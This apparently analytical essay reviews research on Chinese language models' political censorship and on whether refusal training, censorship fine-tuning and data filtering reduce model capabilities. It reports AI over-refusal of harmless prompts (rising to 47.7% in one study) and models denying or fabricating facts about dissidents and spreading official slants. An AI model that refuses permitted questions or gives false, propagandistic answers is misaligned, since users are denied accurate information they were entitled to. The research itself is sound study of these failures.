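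Training on other models' outputs has the opposite effect. The House committee reports that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and attributes much of their apparent progress to this practice. The committee wants restrictions on Chinese AI and may overstate the effect, but any benefit would hide losses from other causes. Suppose scarce chips set a Chinese company back eight months and training on American outputs recovered four. A six-month lag would then leave two months to be explained by censorship and everything else. If the outputs recovered only two months, nothing would be left to explain. Nobody knows either number well enough to estimate the effect of censorship this way.

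Because American models also refuse some political requests, comparing them with Chinese models could at best show how the additional suppression in China affects capabilities. Even that would require holding chips, data, staff and training methods constant.

### Pan and Xu's test of political questions

The gap is much larger on political subjects, and researchers can compare sensitive questions with less sensitive ones in the same models. The most careful study is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026). They wrote 145 questions on Chinese politics based on three sources: events the government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually.

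Pan and Xu put the questions to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2). All but DeepSeek and GPT-4o dated from 2023. They generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, although Ernie Bot had fewer. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable". This rule matched human and model judgments more than 90% of the time.

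BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. With 145 questions, the standard error of a refusal rate is at most about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a gap as large as the one between DeepSeek and the American models. The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers. BaiChuan averaged 172 characters, the fewest of any model, and the Chinese models' answers were still shorter on average after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

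The results on accuracy are less clear-cut. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key components of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to include that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed this test, compared with 6 to 10% for the GPT models (the study left Llama out of this measure because it sometimes replied in English). But BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed only 8.3% of the time, which is within the GPT models' range. BaiChuan's low figure may partly reflect how often it refused to answer. If the 8.3% is a share of all responses, including refusals, about a fifth of the answers it did give were completely inaccurate. The scoring method agreed with human judges 83% of the time, so differences of two or three points between models mean little.

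Pan and Xu found three patterns in the inaccurate answers:

- **Refutation.** Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was one.
- **Avoidance.** An answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites, and said that the government manages the internet according to law.
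- **Fabrication.** One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

These failures may have different causes. The answer about Wei looks like the result of training the model to defer to official sources. The one about Liu could be a guess, made because the training data contained almost nothing about him. Pan and Xu note that inaccurate answers can result from either blocking or sparse knowledge, and their test does not separate the two.

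They tested two other explanations for the gap. One was that Chinese-language training text caused it, in which case the models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models tested in both languages refused more in Chinese, but the difference within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The language of the training text can therefore explain only part of the gap.

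The other explanation is that Chinese models were weaker, or that their makers built them for different customers. To test this, Pan and Xu used 30 less sensitive questions from the set of 145, on subjects such as regulations, historical events and top leaders. They left out dissidents and repression, and checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each subject. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often, the gap with American models narrowed sharply, and answers were of similar length. A general weakness would have affected both sets of questions.

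This control works well for ruling out general weakness as an explanation, but less well for missing training text. Subjects that are easy to find on Baidu are also likely to be common in Chinese training data, so the less sensitive questions differ from the others in how much the models could learn about them, as well as in what developers must suppress.

Pan and Xu's study is observational and covers a limited set of models at particular times, and they say it does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one of them released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That fits a regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM also came from a university, which could explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu kept the wording of each question fixed, although describing Ai Weiwei as an artist rather than a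 pro-democracy activist might change the answer. They also queried the models through programming interfaces, and users of the public apps might see more blocking.

### Newer models differ widely

Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 60% among four Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study. Tests of the models on sale in autumn 2026 show a similar spread, and more of the suppression now takes the form of approved answers rather than refusals.

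*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended questions about China and scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). DeepSeek's R1 had the strongest pro-China lean, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. But China's MiMo V2.6 Pro was less pro-China than three American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and GLM-5.3 Flash, asked whether China violates human rights, answered with a plain yes. DeepSeek's latest model still often refused to answer, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead.

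The same model could also give different answers in different settings. Chinese models were more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and generally less favourable when told that a US company was using them. They also typically leaned less towards Beijing and refused less often when Vals ran them inside software that turns a model into a coding agent. Since the weights were the same, the models must already have been able to produce much of the missing criticism, so on those questions suppression had affected the use of their knowledge more than the knowledge itself.

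Vals also gave models tasks that touched on politics only in passing. Some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China. Users can easily miss such errors because they asked for routine help and have no reason to check the politics of the result.

A benchmark that the German company Aleph Alpha published on 28 September gives a harsher picture. It contains 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and internet censorship, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the study. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers only 17 to 41% of the time, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for the French model Mistral Small. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.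 The Chinese models were mostly balanced on general questions unrelated to China, though Qwen 3.6 ended an answer about censorship in the United States by defending China's approach, much like the drift that CEIAS observed.

Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies and competes with the models it tested, but it published its method and sample answers. Balance is not the same as accuracy, and neither is political lean, which Vals measured on opinions as well as facts. Neither study's headline figure therefore measures the share of political knowledge a model has lost, although a refusal does fail a user who wanted a fact.

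Chinese law doesn't cause every such failure. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, collected more than 4,400 answers in French, English and Chinese. When asked in Chinese about the camps in Xinjiang, the French model Mistral Medium denied their existence in 69 of 70 answers, but it never did so in French or English. China's rules don't apply to Mistral's training, so the more likely source is Chinese-language text or answers copied from other models. American models are also affected, though less severely. In the comparison Osmonbekov reported, Claude Opus's answer in Chinese was the more favourable one 88% of the time.

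Comparing Chinese models with each other is a rough test, but it avoids some of the differences between countries. DeepSeek V4 Pro refuses most sensitive questions, while Vals found that recent models from other Chinese companies, including GLM-5.2's successor, rarely refuse. If training a model to refuse made it much less capable, DeepSeek's model should do noticeably worse on other tasks. Yet it scored within about two points of GLM-5.2 on each of CAISI's tests of software, science and mathematics. This is only one pair of models, with different designs and training, and GLM is also politically constrained. Mendès France found propaganda or refusals in 47% of its answers in English and 64% in Chinese. The comparison is therefore evidence against a large loss of capability from refusal training in particular, but weak evidence about the effect of political training as a whole.

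### Why general benchmarks barely register these failures

The tests in CAISI's table cover mathematics, science and software, and its assessment also covers cybersecurity. None of them includes questions about Chinese politics, so a model could refuse every question about Tiananmen and still get the same scores. The gap of several months on these tests therefore doesn't reflect the political failures, and a model could close it and still have them.

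A broader exam would include some politically sensitive questions, but a handful would barely change the total score. Suppose a censored model scores 50 percentage points lower than its rival on these questions, roughly the gap between DeepSeek and the GPT models if we add up the refusals and complete inaccuracies that Pan and Xu report. An exam of 14,000 questions would need more than 200 sensitive ones to lower the total by about 0.8 points, which is roughly what it takes to distinguish a real difference between two independent scores from chance variation. A method like CAISI's, which gives each model a single capability level, would then record the loss as slightly lower general ability.

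The question format also affects results. Many general exams are multiple-choice, and a model that refuses to write a paragraph about a protest may still choose the right answer. When Vals forced models to answer yes or no, its results sometimes changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about what answer the test expected.

Some Chinese benchmarks may even reward the official line. The China Media Project (2025) examined C-Eval and CMMLU, two widely used tests of general knowledge in Chinese, made up of real exam questions collected from the internet. CMMLU covers literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules, but it also has a section on "security study", with questions about China's military and American strategy. Where the answer key follows the government's position, a model trained to repeat that position gains marks.

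## The cost of suppression through fine-tuning

Testing one model before and after fine-tuning avoids the differences in chips, data and staff that confound comparisons between companies. Researchers have often done this for training that teaches a model to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, but rarely for training that suppresses political content. They call the loss of general capability the alignment tax, or also the safety tax when the training teaches refusal of harmful requests.

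Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give a formal definition. Let J(θ) be the average score of a model with weights θ on harmless reasoning tasks, and let θ₀ be its weights before safety training:

Safety tax = max( 0, J(θ₀) − J(θ) )

A model that scores 80% before training and 77% afterwards has a tax of three points. If its score rises, the tax is zero. Because the definition ignores gains, a training run that changed nothing would still show a positive tax about half the time by chance. Under this definition, a refusal also counts the same as a wrong answer, although only the wrong answer suggests that the model has become less able.

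### How training on one behaviour can harm another

For each batch of training examples, the software calculates a gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient is calculated only from the examples in the batch, so if they are all refusals, it doesn't measure whether a weight also helps the model do algebra.

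Sun and colleagues estimate the damage from a single step as follows:

Tax of one step ≈ −η ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

Here η is the size of the step, g_s is the gradient from the safety examples and g_r is the gradient from the reasoning examples. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. The safety step also improves reasoning if the total is positive, and makes it worse if the total is negative.

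Suppose a model has only two weights. Its reasoning improves if the first weight falls and doesn't depend on the second. Refusal training raises the first weight a little and lowers the second a lot. The loss gradients are g_r = (1, 0) for reasoning and g_s = (−0.5, 1) for refusal. Their dot product is −0.5, and the negative sign means that refusal training harms reasoning, even though it mostly changes a weight that reasoning doesn't use. A real model has billions of weights and stores many overlapping features in them, so some conflict is likely.

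If this account is right, training a model on approved answers about Tiananmen should disturb its knowledge of modern Chinese history more than its algebra. This is a conjecture, because Sun and colleagues trained their models on harmful requests and did not measure gradients for political censorship.

### The early debate

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether a very mild intervention would make models less capable. They placed 14 sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before each task. On two Python programming tests, this made small models significantly worse but improved the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, performance fell slightly, by a similar amount across model sizes. Fine-tuning the models to behave as if the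 conversations were present had a similar effect on Lambada. They cautioned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

OpenAI used a stronger form of fine-tuning to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by paid workers. The workers then ranked the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly. People much preferred the new model's answers, but its scores fell on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English.

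To reduce the loss, Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The model then learned to maximise this objective:

Objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

E stands for an average, x for a user's prompt, y for the model's answer and z for a passage of pretraining text. π is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability that the same model gave before reinforcement learning. The objective has three parts:

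- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer.
- The part with β is a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02.
- The part with γ rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining passages as reinforcement-learning examples, which doubled the training time.

The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, recovered most of what it had lost. The scores below come from tests with a few worked examples in the prompt. All run from 0 to 100, but the scoring rules differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

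| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

A heavier penalty for drifting did not work as well. In experiments on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 100 times its usual value and still could not undo the losses. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to users' prompts, so it does not protect skills that those prompts rarely call for. Pretraining text exercises a much wider range of skills.

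Some of the apparent loss may have been due to the style of the model's answers. Without worked examples, the large model's DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing in pretraining text raised it only to 15.2. DROP compares the model's words with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses marks even when it is right. Worked examples show the model what format to use, and this could explain why the score recovered so much better when they were included.

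InstructGPT also shows that fine-tuning can lower a model's scores without any suppression. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness first during training, even when a request might be harmful. A drop in scores after political fine-tuning could therefore come from the ordinary instruction training that accompanies it.

Anthropic researchers soon reported the opposite result for large models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They trained models of various sizes both to help users and to decline harmful requests, then averaged each model's scores on seven tests of language and knowledge. Small models suffered "severe" losses, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and held level when it did. TriviaQA, a quiz of factual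 knowledge, was the exception among the individual tests. Bai and colleagues point to earlier findings that large models are much less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the InstructGPT model that lost 13 points in translation was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest model. The choice of tests also matters, since Bai and colleagues' seven tests did not include translation, SQuAD or DROP, where InstructGPT lost the most.

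Developers can also reduce the tax after training has finished. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compares a wide range of methods and finds that averaging the model's weights from before and after reinforcement learning is particularly effective:

New weights = α × (weights after) + (1 − α) × (weights before)

The model keeps all of its new training at α = 1 and none of it at α = 0. The paper's own method sets a different α for each group of layers, because some layers can return towards their old values with less harm to the new behaviour. It worked on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, though *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a slight loss of capability remained. In political suppression, moving back towards the old weights may also restore some of the answers that the developer wanted to remove.

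### The safety tax on reasoning models

The debate revived with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three such models, each with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They used two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they compiled, the chain of thought was always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other, a sample from the existing SafeChain dataset, the chain of thought discussed the request at length before the response. Training went through the examples five times.

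The table gives each model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and, in brackets, the share of harmful requests it answered harmfully. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 (60.4) | 35.4 (0.8) | 51.5 (30.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 (50.7) | 40.4 (6.3) | 54.5 (42.1) |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 (29.5) | 34.8 (1.2) | 41.4 (30.5) |

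Fine-tuning s1.1 on DirectRefusal, a set of 1,000 short refusals, lowered its average accuracy across GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. The model had averaged 40.8% before its reasoning training, so the refusals more than cancelled the benefit of that training. Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered the average by only 7 points.

The losses from DirectRefusal are too large to be due to chance. The GPQA percentages match the Diamond subset, which has 198 questions. On a test of that size, two independent scores near 50% must differ by about 10 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, and none of the SafeChain losses on GPQA is that large. The clearest sign that SafeChain reduces capability is s1.1's fall from 91.6% to 87.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500, which is only slightly more than chance would explain.

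Both datasets contained the same number of examples and covered the same kind of request, so the form of the answers probably accounts for much of the difference. A model trained on the same one-line thought thousands of times may learn to reason less on every task. But DirectRefusal also suppressed far more harmful content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answers' form. Huang and colleagues did not train a copy of the models on harmless text for comparison, or report how many wrong answers on the science and mathematics tests were refusals.

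Huang and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, and left open whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect. Their results disagreed with SafeChain, which had reported that its data could make models safer and improve some reasoning scores. The results may differ because SafeChain took its chains of thought from a DeepSeek model, and training text that resembles a model's own writing may harm its performance less. The DeepSeek model in Huang and colleagues' test lost only one point.

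Later work looked for ways to avoid the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including training on data that prompts a model to use the safety knowledge it already has, and freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter chains of thought can give a better balance between safety and reasoning. This suggests that brevity alone did not cause the losses from DirectRefusal, whose chains of thought were all identical as well as short.

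The method that Sun and colleagues proposed in November 2026 acts on the gradients directly. The model trains on safety and reasoning examples together, and whenever the two gradients conflict, the software removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

Corrected g_s = g_s − ( min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖² ) g_r

In the example with two weights, this changes the safety gradient from (−0.5, 1) to (0, 1). Refusal training then leaves the first weight unchanged and still lowers the second. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, any remaining loss of capability comes only from smaller effects that shrink with the square of the step size. The method protects only the abilities covered by its reasoning examples, which include mathematics, coding and questions from several other fields. A developer using it to suppress political content would have to add history questions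 to protect the model's knowledge of history.

They tested the method on small DeepSeek reasoning models and averaged the scores from five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The average rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for the 7-billion one, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for the 14-billion one. These changes are small for such an average, because one of the five tests is the 30-problem AIME, where a single extra correct answer raises the overall average by 0.7 points.

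Five other safety methods lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 2 to 5.6 points. Two of them used standard reinforcement learning with a single reward for safety and lowered it by 3 to 4 points, so the loss is not limited to supervised fine-tuning. The same two methods lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score by only about one point.

In their largest experiment, Sun and colleagues applied their method to the full DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. This casts some doubt on their description of the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". If they used the whole exam, the drop is too large to be due to chance. The benefit of the gradient correction is also uncertain. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on a coding test, but both differences could be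 noise.

### Over-refusal and lost ability

A model that refuses a harmless question gets no marks for it, even if it could have answered correctly. If a model refuses a share r of the questions on a benchmark and answers a share a of the others correctly, its score is:

Score = (1 − r) × a

A model that refuses 5% of the questions and gets 80% of the rest right scores 76%. If it scored 80% before training, the drop comes from its greater reluctance to answer, but someone comparing the two scores might conclude that training had made it worse at the subject.

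Sun and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. The model wrongly refused 4.7% of these prompts before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Its average on the five general tests fell by only 0.7 points, and its ability in mathematics and coding remained almost intact. The increase in refusals had little effect on the general test scores because those tests contain few questions that sound dangerous.

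Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training data reduced wrongful refusals to 22.3%, but the model's average score for resisting harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

Counting refusals separately is the simplest way to distinguish reluctance from lost ability. Researchers can also score only the questions a model answers, but this can mislead if the model tends to refuse hard questions. Wrong answers are harder to interpret. When Huang and colleagues asked s1.1 for the Spanish "f word", it found one after long reasoning. After training on SafeChain, the model replied that Spanish has no direct equivalent beginning with that letter, but mentioned a form of the same word in passing. Huang and colleagues suggest that its reasoning had deteriorated. However, the model still had at least part of the knowledge, much like the Chinese models that deny facts about dissidents.

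### Fine-tuning for political censorship

The most direct experiment on political content is *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 10,000 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored but three American models did not flag as unsafe. R1 gave a stock pro-China answer to 97.3% of them and refused the rest, in both cases without its usual chain of thought. These responses resemble the DirectRefusal examples that badly damaged the models in Huang and colleagues' study, yet R1 was among the best models of its time at mathematics. DeepSeek's technical report describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that trained for harmlessness and reasoning together, which may have protected R1's reasoning much as pretraining text protected InstructGPT.

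Naseh and colleagues then tested whether they could pass R1's censorship on to another model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without making it less capable. They used distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. They trained versions of Qwen on 1,000 reasoning examples plus between 0 and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, then asked each version 200 new questions about Taiwan. The model censored 82% of its answers after training on ten censored examples and 95.5% after training on 30. When the ten examples were identical refusals instead of R1's stock answers, it censored 98.5%.

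The version with no censored examples is the right control, because it received the same reasoning training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests.

| Censored examples added | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 41.9 | 84.6 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 41.9 | 81.0 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 23.0 | 46.0 | 82.2 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 44.9 | 81.0 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 43.0 | 82.8 |
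| 30 | 20.0 | 43.4 | 81.2 |

Naseh and colleagues conclude that performance was "largely unaffected". That is a fair reading, but all six censored versions scored lower than the control on MATH-500, by an average of 3.2 points. The censored versions scored higher than the original Qwen model, which got 77.0%, so comparing them only with that model would hide the possible loss.

The loss is probably not real, or at least not caused by the censorship. On 500 problems, two independent scores at this level need to differ by almost 5 points before chance becomes unlikely, and the largest gap is 4.6. All six comparisons also use the same control, so one lucky control run would make every censored version look worse. If censorship were harming the model's mathematics, 30 examples should do more damage than one, but the two versions scored almost the same. On GPQA Diamond, the censored versions did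 as well as the control or better. The experiment makes a large loss unlikely, but ruling out a loss of two or three points would require repeated runs with different random seeds.

The side effects were clearer outside the benchmarks. As Naseh and colleagues added more examples about Taiwan, the model also began to censor other subjects sensitive in China. It increasingly answered questions about biology, chemistry and physics without any chain of thought. The answers were not necessarily wrong, but a model that stops reasoning is likely to do worse on hard problems. So the model had learned something broader than a rule about Taiwan. However, these tests would not detect emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad conduct on unrelated subjects.

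Reasoning ability can also pass from one model to another with almost none of the overt censorship. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Naseh and colleagues gave these models the same 10,000 prompts, and each censored 0.3% or less. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* nevertheless found evasions in smaller models of this kind. Both findings can be true, because Naseh and colleagues counted only refusals and stock answers and would have missed a subtler slant.

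Thirty examples is very little political training. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used far more to bring a model into line with official Chinese positions. They continued the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter Chinese version of Meta's Llama 3 on 33.7 gigabytes of official news, government websites, policy documents and books. They then fine-tuned it on 940,000 examples, about 100,000 of them from general-purpose datasets. Finally, they trained it on 64,000 answers to provocative questions, which one model wrote and another screened for evasiveness. Training on this scale is more likely than a handful of stock answers to reduce a model's capabilities.

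Gao and colleagues report no scores in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so their work cannot show whether fine-tuning made their model less capable. They tested it on 174 questions about sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity, and another model gave each answer up to five points for agreement with mainstream Chinese values. Their model averaged 4.80 in Chinese and 4.59 in English, compared with 2.86 and 2.10 for GPT-4o. Under the scoring rules, a false statement and one that completely contradicts China's position both get one point, so a high score shows agreement with that position but doesn't establish accuracy.

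The study includes one sign of factual weakness. On questions about the 1969 clash between China and the Soviet Union at Zhenbao Island, the new model's answers took the approved side but got the time and place wrong. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may lose historical knowledge during training. But a closely related model without their political training also made historical errors about the clash, so the weakness may predate that training.

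The researchers leave preserving the model's core capabilities to future work. They have released their dataset of approved answers, so others could measure part of any loss in capability. They could train one copy of a model on that dataset and another on the same amount of ordinary Chinese text, then give both the same general tests.

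## The cost of filtering the training data

Filtering political content out of the training data prevents a model from learning it, whereas fine-tuning can train a model not to output what it has already learned. Filtering also removes anything else the text would have taught, so if censored text helps models with other subjects, experiments on filtering should show worse performance on those subjects.

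Since 2023, researchers have run several experiments comparing similar models trained with and without toxic language, medical text or weapons-related biology. None of these experiments removed political history, so applying their results to political censorship requires some justification.

### How a filter works

The simplest filter uses a keyword list and drops any document that contains too many of the listed terms. Because harmless documents also use these terms, developers often add a classifier, which scores how likely each document is to be about the unwanted subject. They then discard every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of the unwanted text, but also more harmless text.

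When the unwanted subject is rare, most of the discarded text can be harmless even if the classifier seldom makes mistakes. Let q be the subject's share of the corpus, r the share of that text the filter catches, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of all other text that the filter discards by mistake. The share of discarded text that really is about the subject is then:

Precision = r q / ( r q + f (1 − q) )

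Suppose a corpus has one trillion tokens, and one billion of them (0.1%) are about the target topic. A filter with a 2% false-positive rate discards about 20 billion unrelated tokens. If it also catches 95% of the target tokens, only 4.5% of what it removes is on topic. To raise that share to about half, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%.

Losing 20 billion tokens, or 2% of the corpus, would hardly matter if the losses were random, but a filter's mistakes cluster in subjects related to its target. A filter for the Tiananmen protests will rarely flag a page of algebra, but it may well flag a history of the Cold War, an essay on constitutional law or an old news report. If history, law and news make up a tenth of the corpus and account for all the mistakes, the model loses a fifth of its text on those subjects.

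China's technical standard encourages this kind of overblocking. It bars data sources with more than 5% forbidden content, so a provider must discard a news archive with 6% forbidden content, including the harmless 94%. The standard also limits how much forbidden text may remain in the training data, but not how much harmless text a provider may discard.

### The case for keeping unwanted text

Early experiments on toxic language suggested that filtering makes models less capable. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested filters on the Pile, a large open corpus. A toxicity filter that removed 9.2% of the data reduced the model's tendency to write toxic text by about 18%, on a combined measure, and its ability to recognise such text by about 1%. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same study also found lower scores in most areas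 of question answering after toxicity filtering. Losses on tasks unrelated to toxicity are what we would expect if filtering does general damage.

Li and colleagues instead added toxic text. They trained models with about one billion parameters on a cleaned web corpus mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25%, and they trained each version twice with different random seeds. As the share grew, the models became better at recognising toxic text. Scores on MMLU, the broad academic exam, also rose with moderate amounts of 4chan text.

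The added text also made toxic behaviour easier to suppress later. Toxicity scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes, and preference training teaches the model to favour the better of two answers.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
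| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Weak steering reduced the two models' ability to predict ordinary text by about the same amount. Li and colleagues think that when a model has seen little toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. With steering, the benefit of including toxic text was greatest when it made up 10% of the training data and shrank beyond that.

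The gain in general knowledge is less convincing. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as they added 4chan posts. No model had less clean text than the others, but the better models had trained on more text overall. Adding the same quantity of harmless forum posts might have helped as much. Models this small, trained on so little text, also probably score close to guessing on MMLU.

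### Removing dangerous knowledge

Later experiments removed specific knowledge and found much smaller side effects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that might help someone make a weapon, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They used another language model to extract 6,178 technical terms, such as "phlebovirus", from papers on the subject, and flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms.

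The strictest version of the filter discarded all flagged documents, which removed 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of a smaller collection, rich in scientific papers, used in the last stage of training. In other versions, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept many of them. The whole filtering process, including the classifier, added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

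The table gives the percentage of correct answers. On the weapons-related questions, the model rated each of four possible answers without seeing the others, so guessing would score 25%.

| Filter | Weapons-related biology | MMLU | PIQA (everyday physics) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | HellaSwag (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Keywords throughout | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
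| Keywords, with classifier in the last stage | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |

All three filters lowered the weapons-related score to about the level of guessing. The average score on the four general tests was 56.1% without a filter and between 55.5% and 57.9% with one, so O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering did no apparent net harm to unrelated abilities.

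One result casts slight doubt on that conclusion. With the keyword filter alone, the MMLU score fell by 1.7 points, and on an exam of about 14,000 questions, a gap of more than about 1.2 points is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. When a classifier in the last stage spared harmless documents, the score hardly fell, although the filtering limited the model's knowledge of weapons just as much. This suggests that the loss came from removing harmless documents. But each version was trained only once, and the filtered models' LAMBADA scores differ by almost 7 points for no obvious reason, so the MMLU drop could also be due to chance variation in training. Some of the drop may be in biology, which supplies four of the exam's 57 subjects.

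The filters certainly removed a great deal of harmless text. For another model, O'Brien and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold so that it discarded only documents it rated as probably dangerous, which removed 0.94% of the main corpus. If that is close to the true share of dangerous text, about nine in ten of the documents that the keyword list removed were harmless. The classifier had a much lower threshold in the versions in the table, and it discarded a news report on oil prices that mentioned COVID-19 and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

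General scores held up despite the filter's many mistakes, which is the best evidence that overblocking does little harm to general capability. But the design of the experiment helped. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, and the tests had few questions on what was missing. MMLU, for example, dates from 2020, so a model trained without much of the text on the pandemic's economic effects would score almost as well on it.

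The filtered models could still understand and use the missing facts when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Similarly, a model trained without material on a political topic might be able to use an uncensored search engine to answer questions that it could not answer alone.

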